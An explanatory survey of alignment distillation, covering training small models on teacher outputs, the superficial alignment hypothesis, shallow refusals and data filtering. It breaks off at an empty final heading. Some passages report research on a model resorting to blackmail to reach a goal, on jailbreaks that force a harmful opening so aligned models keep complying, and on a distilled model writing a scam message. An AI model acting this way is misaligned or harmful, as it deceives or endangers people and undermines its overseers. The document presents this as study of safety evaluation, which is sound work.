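# Alignment distillation: training smaller language models to follow instructions and preferences from a larger teacher

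## Teachers, students and what alignment means here

Alignment distillation is a family of methods that train one language model, the student, on signals from another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger and already behaves as its developers want. The signals can be answers the teacher generated, its rankings of several answers, or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. Developers want the student to follow instructions, favor better answers over worse ones and, in some projects, refuse harmful requests. They also want it to cost far less to run than the teacher.

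In AI research, "alignment" can refer to broad questions, such as whether a system's goals match those of humanity. In work on distillation, it nearly always refers only to how a model behaves on a set of test prompts.

### From next-token prediction to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In pretraining, developers feed the model huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its parameters (its billions of numerical weights) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is called a base model.

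A base model is trained to predict the next token of text such as a web page, which is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, therefore called the pretraining objective "misaligned". For example, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked LLaMA-13B, a base model with 13 billion parameters, what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and then for three examples of how this affects daily life. It gave three near-copies of a line about increasing the money supply. A version further trained on conversations wrote about interest rates, inflation and employment. The base LLaMA models did well on standard knowledge tests, so their poor answers came largely from failing to apply their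 knowledge to the user's request.

Developers teach models that habit in post-training, usually in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of example answers. The second is preference training, which uses comparisons between answers. For InstructGPT, the model that established this approach, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning. The contractors also ranked the model's outputs for another 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which output a contractor would prefer. Reinforcement learning then pushed the language model towards outputs with a high predicted reward. Many later projects drop the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs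 of preferred and rejected answers.

The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter base GPT-3. This is an encouraging result for small models, because post-training made up for a hundredfold difference in size, at least on the prompts OpenAI's customers were sending. Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves. A student that learns from such a model learns those people's preferences indirectly.

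### Knowledge distillation

Distillation is older than chatbots. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on the theory of distillation, traces it to Bucilua and colleagues, who in 2006 had a large model label synthetic data and trained a small one on the labels. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Training can be slow and use an enormous amount of computation, but a service with many users needs fast answers that take little computation, so they trained a cumbersome model first and then transferred its knowledge to a small one for deployment.

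Their central observation concerns wrong answers. An image classifier that sees a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far tinier one to "carrot". Those ratios hold information about how the classifier generalises, and a plain label ("BMW") throws it away. Hinton and colleagues therefore trained the student to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities, which they called soft targets. Because the interesting numbers are so close to zero, they first flattened the distribution with a temperature T. If zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, the probability becomes

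qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 2 and −3. At the normal temperature of 1, the truck gets a probability of about 0.03 percent and the carrot about 0.0002 percent, so neither would have much effect on the student's training. At a temperature of 5, the three probabilities are roughly 78, 16 and 6 percent. The student is trained at the high temperature and then used at a temperature of 1.

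On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. The researchers then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected one parameter that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 percent of the threes in the test. It had learned about threes from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to pictures of other digits, so a teacher's outputs can evidently convey information about more than the example they label.

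A language model makes a new classification at each position in a text, with its vocabulary in place of the image classes. A developer can train the student to match the teacher's probabilities at every position. A cruder method, distilled SFT, has the teacher write complete answers and fine-tunes the student on them as if a person had written them. Most chat models that people call "distilled" were trained this way.

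### Text only, or probabilities too

The choice often depends on how much access the teacher's owner allows. With black-box access, a developer can only send prompts and read the replies. *SODA* (2026) describes this as the practical reality with proprietary models such as GPT-5 or Claude, and fine-tuning on the teacher's text as the default method in that setting. White-box access, as *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it, includes the teacher's token-level probabilities or its internal representations. A developer who can download the teacher's weights has both.

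Training on written answers needs only black-box access, and so does training on rankings, since the teacher can write out its scores as text. DPO uses probabilities, but only those of the student and a frozen copy of it, both of which the developer has. Methods that match the teacher's probabilities word by word need white-box access, and so does standard on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each word. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that these methods also usually require teacher and student to share a vocabulary, because otherwise their probabilities refer to different tokens. *SODA* discusses one workaround for closed teachers, which trains a second network to score the teacher's answers above the student's and rewards the student for raising its own score.

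### Why developers distil, and how the practice grew

Good human data is expensive because, as *Self-Instruct* (2022) explains, annotators need creativity to invent new tasks and expertise to solve them. *Self-Instruct* instead had a pretrained model generate tasks and answers, filtered them, and trained the model on its own output. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used a stronger model to write the data. They gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 a set of 175 human-written examples to imitate, collected 52,000 instructions with answers for under $500, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them for under $100. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) followed seventeen days later. A group of university researchers fine-tuned this 13-billion-parameter model for around $300 on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. These projects reproduced only the fine-tuning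 stage. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) added the preference stage, using GPT-4's ratings instead of human ones, and put the phrase "distillation of LM alignment" in their title. They noted that careful collection of human feedback, as Meta had done for its Llama 2 chat models, often comes "at enormous cost at scale".

The other saving comes each time someone uses the trained model, and it keeps distillation relevant now that the best models are very large. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, from October 2026, uses a frontier teacher to train small students as web-browsing agents, because a 4-billion-parameter model typically isn't competent enough to improve by learning from itself.

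The same economics have made distillation contentious. Wright (2026), in *What Is AI Model Distillation?*, recounts that soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of distilling the model behind ChatGPT. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude, and in June it accused Alibaba of the same. These allegations concern copied capabilities more than copied manners, but fine-tuning on a teacher's text does not separate the two. Permission was already an issue with Alpaca, whose makers barred commercial use partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to build competing models.

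### Three senses of alignment and their tests

*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose their models' values, found that almost every project aimed for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Research on distillation divides a little differently, by what people test.

Intent alignment means answering in the way the user wants. It is the helpfulness part, and three benchmarks dominate.

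- MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. A strong model, usually GPT-4, grades the answers from 1 to 10.
- AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. As Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, explain, a judge model compares each answer with a baseline model's answer, and the score is the win rate.
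- IFEval does without a judge. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. A harder successor, IFBench, has 58 types, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026).

Judge models need to be used with care, although GPT-4 agreed with human raters over 80 percent of the time in Zheng and colleagues' tests, about as often as humans agreed with each other. The length of an answer affects the scores these models give. When Dubois and colleagues asked one GPT-4 model for concise answers, its AlpacaEval win rate was 22.9 percent, and when they asked for detailed answers it was 64.3 percent. Their corrected score moved only from 41.9 to 51.6. Distilled models add another problem, because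 the judge is often the teacher or a closely related model. Tunstall and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their results, since GPT-4 has a known bias towards models distilled from it.

Refusal, the second sense, means declining harmful requests. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests a model complies with, so lower is safer. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) standardised it over 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, which testers combine with techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has 440 unsafe instructions spread evenly over 44 topics. It classifies each response as fulfilment or refusal by its content, so an answer that opens with an apology and then gives the help counts as fulfilment. Neither benchmark's score measures usefulness, so a model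 that refuses everything has a perfect ASR.

The remaining category is wider dispositions, which are unprompted tendencies that appear across many answers. Examples include truthfulness, social bias, and an attitude that shows up on unrelated topics. Researchers test these one at a time.

Success in one sense of alignment is weak evidence of success in the others. Compared with GPT-3, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on one benchmark and produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respect, but it did not significantly improve on two tests of social bias. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both. The helpfulness models did best on ordinary helpfulness tests, but the harmlessness models beat them on tests that penalise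 answers that look helpful but are imprecise. Models trained for both did not consistently come close to those trained for one goal, so the relation is not a simple trade-off that one could correct for. Gains can also be uneven within intent alignment. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), choosing a better subset of the training data raised scores for knowledge and answer quality without a matching gain on IFEval.

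Zephyr, the most relevant example here, scored above Llama 2-Chat, a model ten times its size, on MT-Bench, but Tunstall and colleagues said they had not considered safety. When they asked it for a scam text message, it wrote one that offered a fake iPhone prize and asked for bank details, then added a note that the message was for educational purposes. This counts as fulfilling the request under SORRY-Bench's rule. The likely cause is that the training set contained few harmful requests, which gave Zephyr little to learn refusal from. Tunstall and colleagues thought that adding such requests to the preference stage would probably help. The base model may also matter. Zephyr was fine-tuned from Mistral 7B, and Xie and colleagues found that Mistral's models complied with unsafe requests far more often than Claude 2 or Gemini 1.5 did.

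## The difference between copying style and copying alignment

A student model can copy its teacher's style without learning to make the same choices. Style is what a reader can see in a single answer, such as its length, tone, lists or hedges. Alignment is a rule for choosing among possible answers, and the rule has to hold in situations absent from the training data. A single polite refusal doesn't show which requests a model will refuse, so a tester needs many prompts, including some unlike anything in training.

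Several rules can produce the same examples, so examples alone often don't determine which rule a model learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter base model on synthetic documents explaining a set of cheese preferences. The first copy's documents explained the preferences by affordability, and the second's by a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats that expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. On other subjects, the first model favoured cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. A student that sees only its teacher's answers has no documents explaining which rule produced them.

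Style still has value. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert argues that how a text presents information is part of what it conveys. He notes that people credit the Llama 3 chat models' high scores on Arena, where users vote between models' answers, to a more fun personality. Separating style from alignment matters because they need different tests and imitation can produce one without the other.

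### Why imitation teaches style first

Distilled SFT minimises a quantity called the loss, which falls as the student's probability for the teacher's answer rises:

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and yₜ is the token at position t. Every token has the same weight. Most tokens in a chat answer carry its form: the opening, the connecting words, the list numbers, the closing summary. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and only one of them is the fact the user wanted. Before training, the student gives that token a probability of 1 percent and each of the others 50 percent, so the loss is about 143. If training raises the others to 90 percent and leaves the fact where it was, the loss falls to about 26. The student has got rid of 82 percent of its loss and still gets the fact wrong.

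The student is also trained only on good answers, so it gets no direct information about what makes other answers worse. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) measured this effect on school maths problems. Supervised training on the preferred solutions alone also raised the probability of the rejected ones, almost to the same level. This makes sense if a wrong solution shares most of its wording with a right one. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected solutions, with an extra term for the preferred one, widened the gap between the two probabilities. For Zephyr, Tunstall and colleagues likewise compared imitation alone with imitation followed by training on rankings.

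The teacher's wording also reflects the teacher's knowledge. A large model may state a date flatly because the date was common in its pretraining data, while a small student may not reliably remember it. Training can teach the student that date, but also teaches it to state dates flatly, including ones it has to guess. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts may also make the student less accurate about facts it already knew. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites 2024 work by Gekhman and colleagues suggesting that models may learn new facts more slowly than familiar ones, and that these errors may appear once the new facts are learned. Copied hedges are unreliable too, because they mark gaps in the teacher's knowledge rather than the student's.

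*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) gives a small example, using students with under a billion parameters. Some learned from a model trained to reason at length, and others from an ordinary model of the same size. The reasoning teacher's article summaries scored 88.6 on a quality checklist, against 68.8 for the ordinary teacher's, and its students also wrote better summaries. But its students were no more faithful to the articles, scoring 73.1 for faithfulness against 77.8 for the other students, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

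### The imitation study of 2023

The best-known test of this problem came soon after Alpaca and Vicuna, when many people thought that cheaply imitating ChatGPT would let open models catch up with it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. The data included about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, along with answers from a research dataset and from chatbots on Discord. About 70 crowd workers then blindly compared answers from the imitation model and ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, and rated roughly 70 percent of the imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

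Standard benchmarks gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, ChatGPT scored 31. The 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20 before broad imitation and 15 after it, and the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 17 to 10. Scores for general knowledge and coding didn't improve either, and adding more imitation data didn't help.

To explain the crowd workers' enthusiasm, the researchers compared the style of each model's answers with ChatGPT's. They also compared two sets of ChatGPT's answers with each other to get a rough ceiling on stylistic similarity.

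| Measure | LLaMA before imitation | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The imitation was close to the upper limit on all four measures. When a user asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the student's answer had the same overview, list of differences and summary as ChatGPT's, but its content was completely wrong. A crowd worker without the right expertise could easily miss the errors. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers'.

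Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions resembling those in Natural Questions, it scored 27 on that benchmark. Using a larger base model helped more than adding imitation data. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to extract knowledge it already has.

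These benchmarks measured knowledge and skill, so they are only indirect evidence about alignment. The study's closest test of alignment was on toxic language, where the students improved with more imitation data and learned to abstain much as ChatGPT did. Gudibande and colleagues described this as inheriting the teacher's safety "style". Users would still see a real change in behaviour, although the test didn't establish how far it would extend to unfamiliar requests.

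The pessimism about skills now looks dated. The researchers themselves had cautioned that they tried only supervised training on simply collected data. More recent students train on the long written reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1, and they do improve. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared six R1 students of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters with the instruction-tuned versions of the same base models. The students averaged 90.0 percent accuracy on six sets of reasoning problems, and the instruction-tuned models averaged 85.7 percent. Some of the gain may come from style. According to *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), a distilled model used logical connectors and humanlike phrases about as often as R1 did, and R1's way of reasoning is probably more effective. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability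 Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that good enough demonstrations may teach a student behaviour it would never have produced by itself.

Yet the R1 students also show that a model can copy its teacher's habit of reasoning at length without matching that length to a problem's difficulty as well as the teacher does. Hu and colleagues measured difficulty by how long people took over each problem. The amount R1 wrote had an average correlation of 0.64 with that time, compared with 0.34 for the students and 0.53 for comparison models that had never trained on R1's reasoning. The students also used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as the comparison models, and this multiplier was roughly constant. The comparison is a little rough, because Hu and colleagues counted only the reasoning section for the students and the whole answer for the comparison models.

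### The case that alignment is mostly format

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that alignment is mostly a matter of format, which would weaken the distinction between copying style and copying alignment. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. If they are right, a student that has copied the teacher's format has copied most of its alignment.

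If the hypothesis is right, a small number of examples should be enough, so the researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which they called LIMA, on only 1,000. They collected 750 from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and added 250 more, most of which they wrote themselves in a uniform, helpful tone. They used no preference training. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better 43 percent of the time. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, the figure was 65 percent. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

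The researchers also tested LIMA on 20 prompts unlike anything in its training data and rated 45 percent of its answers excellent and another 35 percent acceptable. LIMA could hold a conversation although its training set contained no dialogues, and adding 30 made it much better at this. These results are serious evidence against the idea that a few examples can teach only a surface style.

For more direct evidence, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared an aligned model with its base version in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had the aligned model write an answer, always picking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's token. Over 1,000 examples, that token was the base model's top choice 77.7 percent of the time and among its top three 92.2 percent of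 the time.

The tokens outside the base model's top three predictions were mostly words such as "However", "Here", "Thank" and "cannot". In an answer about dog breeds, the word "Chihuahua" and facts about the breed's size came unchanged from the base model. The differences were largest near the start of an answer and shrank as it went on. The pattern appeared in three pairs of models, including a distilled student, Vicuna, and its base.

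Lin and colleagues then tried replacing alignment training with a prompt containing general instructions and three example answers in a polite, well-structured style. With strong base models, this matched or beat the aligned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B on their set of 1,000 instructions. If a prompt with three examples can do that, the base model must already have been capable of nearly everything alignment training appeared to add.

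### Replies and later tests

One weakness of the token comparison is that it ignores the consequences of each token. "Cannot" is a single token, but it may decide whether the user gets instructions for a crime. The comparison also gives the base model every earlier token of the aligned model's answer. Once an answer begins with "I cannot help with", even a base model will probably continue with a refusal. The high agreement therefore shows that a base model can follow a course the aligned model has set, but not that it would have set the same course itself. Lin and colleagues made a related point in favour of the hypothesis, arguing that the right opening is enough to draw out the base model's knowledge.

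LIMA's training data included 13 examples of how to handle harmful or toxic requests. The model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues found that it was more likely to respond unsafely when the intent was implicit, where it had to recognize that a refusal was needed as well as know how to write one.

Other researchers tested the claim about data in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024). The paper reports that accuracy kept rising as a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples, most predictably on reasoning tasks such as maths and coding. A thousand examples may therefore be too few to train a skilled assistant, even if they are enough to train a pleasant one.

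Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested the hypothesis with a distillation experiment. A language model passes text through many layers, and the final one converts the result into a score for each possible next token. They froze everything in a Llama 2 base model except that final layer, which they trained to match the token probabilities of Llama 2-Chat. They reasoned that a student restricted in this way can change which words it chooses but not how it processes the question.

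For refusals and toxic language, this was enough to match the chat model fully. For maths, it recovered on average 58 percent of the chat model's improvement, and for truthfulness 78 percent. In maths, the restricted student could copy the chat model's step-by-step layout and still get the arithmetic wrong. On a problem about the cost of pastries, it got each subtotal right but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. The layout still helped, since the base model had added up three of the prices without multiplying by the quantities.

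That result suggests that refusal may be the most superficial part of alignment and easy to copy, but the student still needs a teaching signal that contains it. In the same experiments, training on ordinary assistant style didn't produce refusal. On a harm score where lower is safer and the chat model scored 1.00, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 3.84 before fine-tuning on LIMA's examples and 4.63 after. The fine-tuning probably made the model better at answering requests of all kinds, including harmful ones.

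Part of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced it with an amount of information. They define the complexity of a task T, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a target score:

C(T at δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

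Here θ is the model's weights, P is a program and δ is the target score. The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of changes to the weights. In this version, the hypothesis is that pretraining makes many otherwise complex tasks achievable with short programs.

The programs they found were often tiny. On a test of school maths, the pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2 percent. The best scores on following checkable instructions required slightly over a megabyte. Post-training made the programs much shorter, and programs longer than about a kilobyte then made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also disputed Chen's test, because they saw no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a final layer can extract.

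This is good evidence that adapting a pretrained model takes little information, but that information need not be about style. The rule "Choose the affordable option" is only a few words long, but it applies to art and transport as much as to cheese. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested maths, translation and instruction following, so their results don't show how much information it takes to specify when to refuse or what to value.

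The most recent test, *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), compared six base models with their post-trained versions. Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal activity, and checked whether the models' answers used the same information. For statements containing a negation, probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training fixed their answers. This fits the view that post-training helps a model use what it already represents.

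But when the models had to judge whether a German text was written by a person or an AI, post-training made their answers worse on average, although the probes still separated the two kinds of text well. In the two models whose developers had released intermediate versions, the change happened during supervised fine-tuning and was in the early layers, far from the layers that determine the output words.

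Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model got better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but its judgements of chat messages were reversed. This small amount of data changed the model's judgement, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict, but did not ensure that the model learned a rule that works on every kind of text.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a case closer to what people usually mean by alignment. The Anthropic researchers wanted a model to stop taking unethical actions, such as blackmail, to reach a goal. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 model-written transcripts in which the assistant resisted a very similar temptation, but the rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. They then generated new answers using extra instructions that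 led the assistant to discuss its ethical reasons more often, and removed those instructions before training. The rate dropped to about 3 percent.

Both sets of transcripts showed the same conduct, so the model evidently learned something from the reasons that it didn't learn from the conduct alone. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. This is better evidence that the model learned a general rule, because the training conversations looked so different from the test. But training on scenarios close to the test lowered the measured rate without improving results on separate, broader assessments.

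### Refusals and their opening words

Refusal is the clearest case in which a stylistic habit can be mistaken for a rule. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. Aligned models nearly always begin their refusals with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". When the researchers made a base model start with the same phrase, it became almost as safe as an aligned one. They also found that an aligned model often kept complying once they had made it start.

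Both usual training methods allow this shortcut. People who write example answers don't normally start helping with a crime and then refuse, so supervised fine-tuning data rarely includes examples of recovering from a harmful opening. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalised for continuing one. A student trained on its teacher's ordinary refusals has the same gap in its data, so it may refuse every plain request in a test and still have learned little beyond how to start a refusal.

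Shallow refusal isn't inevitable, though. Qi and colleagues made models more robust by adding training examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training that suppressed unsafe text much further into the answer, with an effect 2.7 times as strong as standard DPO's between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity can still distinguish harmful from harmless content deep into an answer, most clearly when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. As in Laubrock's experiments, the model represents relevant information that the text it is writing doesn't reflect.

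### What would show that a student has learned more

A high score on prompts like those in the training set doesn't show whether a student has copied its teacher's alignment or only its style. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, warns that a student may match its teacher's outputs on such prompts without taking on the behaviour that made them reliable. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) similarly argues that the usual tests of on-policy distillation don't separate local fitting from a broader transfer of the teacher's behaviour, so it tests students when training and testing differ in language, length of reasoning or subject. Changing the subject isn't enough by itself, because a student can carry a stylistic habit over to new subjects too. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) tests for such a habit by checking whether a student copies a teacher's incidental use of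 Spanish.

A better test would keep style constant while the right choice changes. For refusal, the tester could pair prompts that look alike but call for opposite responses, such as how to kill a frozen computer program and how to kill a neighbour's dog. For helpfulness, the tester could write two answers of the same length, tone and layout, only one of which does what the user asked, and check to which one the student assigns a higher probability. The prompts should come from subjects absent from the training data. A second student, trained on answers with the same style but without the teacher's pattern of choices, would serve as a control. If the distilled student agrees with the teacher clearly more often than it did before training, and more often than the control does, it has learned more than style.

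## Training on the teacher's answers

Distilled SFT has four steps. A developer collects or generates prompts, has the teacher answer them, filters the results and fine-tunes the student on what remains. The first three steps produce a dataset C of pairs (x, y), where x is a prompt and y is the teacher's answer. The last step looks for the student π that maximises

E[log π(y | x)], with (x, y) drawn from C

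This is the average log-probability that the student gives to the teacher's answers, so maximising it means minimising the loss described earlier. For example, the prompt might be "Name a yellow fruit" and the teacher's answer "A banana." If the student gives the three tokens ("A", "banana" and the full stop) probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the answer has a probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6. Training adjusts the student's parameters to raise the token probabilities. If they rise to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, the answer's probability becomes 0.27 and its log-probability about −1.3. The prompt only provides context, so the student isn't trained to predict it.

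"A lemon" would have been just as good an answer, but training will probably lower its probability because the teacher happened to write something else. If the teacher answered the same prompt many times, "a lemon" would appear about as often as the teacher's probability for it implies. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, point out that training on sampled tokens is, on average, equivalent to one way of matching the teacher's full probabilities, but that the two methods can still give different results when data is limited and the student is small.

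### UltraChat and the habits a student inherits

Tunstall and colleagues used the UltraChat dataset to train Zephyr. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023) introduced UltraChat to cover the range of things people might ask an AI assistant. GPT-3.5 Turbo generated its 1.47 million dialogues, which span 30 topics and 20 types of text.

The first student, trained on the whole collection, often capitalised words incorrectly. It also opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was "How do I clean my car?" Tunstall and colleagues traced both problems to the data. They used software to correct the capitalisation in about 5 percent of the dataset, then applied filters that favoured helpful dialogues and removed the unwanted phrases. This left about 200,000 dialogues, or one in seven.

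The phrase about personal experiences makes sense if a user asks a chatbot about its childhood, but the student had learned the phrase without learning when to use it. The capitalisation errors show that a fault can become a visible habit without being common in the data. The training objective treats every token the teacher wrote as correct, so it trains the student to copy the teacher's quirks along with its good answers.

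Filtering helps only with quirks that someone has noticed, and developers often notice them first in the student. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, says that some of the models made up knowledge cutoff dates and began answers with "As an AI language model". The team linked these habits to mentions of date cutoffs in the synthetic training data and removed those examples before training later versions.

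### Finding prompts

*Self-Instruct* and Alpaca start with a few human-written tasks and have a model write more like them. Tunstall and colleagues describe a variant in which the teacher answers a prompt and then rewrites the prompt in light of its answer to produce the next example. Magpie, a 2024 method, needs no starting tasks. The text used to train chat models contains a marker wherever a user's message begins, and an aligned model given only this marker continues with something a user might ask. The other main source of prompts is real users, through collections such as WildChat, which contains logs of conversations with ChatGPT.

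The source of the prompts may matter less than which model answers them. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a 4-billion-parameter student on one teacher's answers to each of two sets of 100,000 prompts. The student scored 13.6 with Magpie's prompts and 14.9 with a mixture of human-written and synthetic ones. With different teachers answering the mixed prompts, its scores ranged from 5.7 to 16.2.

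The best number of examples depends on the goal. LIMA used 1,000 to train a pleasant assistant, while *Olmo 3* (2025), the successor to OLMo 2, used about 2.27 million to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. A third of these are maths examples, with up to 16 different solutions per problem.

Variety matters because a student tends to improve most at the kind of task it has practised. To choose their mixture, the Olmo developers began with 100,000 reasoning examples and tested the effect of adding up to 100,000 examples of another kind. Some of the results were:

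| Training data | Checkable instructions (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning examples only | 35.7 | 19.0 | 35.4 |
| + prompts with precise instructions | 70.4 | 34.2 | 25.0 |
| + conversations with real users | 48.8 | 38.5 | 28.7 |
| + safety prompts | 40.9 | 33.0 | 31.7 |
| + multilingual prompts | 39.6 | 30.2 | 30.5 |

Adding precise instructions to the training data nearly doubled the IFEval score, and adding user conversations improved chat the most. But each addition lowered the coding score. The larger mixtures also contained more data overall, so the gains aren't due to variety alone. The losses are harder to attribute to the extra data, and they suggest that a developer who tunes the data for one benchmark should keep checking the others.

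### Filtering the answers

Using a judge to pick the best of several teacher answers has shown only a small benefit, smaller than the benefit of avoiding the worst answers. Xu and colleagues had one teacher write five answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and trained students on the best answer, an ordinary sample or the worst answer. One student scored 13.9 when trained on the best answers, 13.8 on ordinary samples and 12.0 on the worst answers. Another scored 17.4, 16.8 and 15.1.

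Tunstall and colleagues fine-tuned their student a second time, on the answers GPT-4 had rated highest out of four, and its MT-Bench score fell from 6.64 to 6.19 and its AlpacaEval win rate from 85.7 to 78.5 percent. This result doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because the new answers came from a mixture of models and the student had already had one round of training. But it shows that answers a judge rates highly aren't always good training material.

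Filtering is simpler when a program can check the answer. *Olmo 3* generated up to 16 solutions for each coding prompt and used test cases written by GPT-4.1 to find the correct ones. For prompts with precise instructions, it used a program to confirm that the answer obeyed each constraint. No such program exists for qualities that are hard to specify, such as tact or good advice, so they are the hardest to filter for.

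### Choosing the teacher

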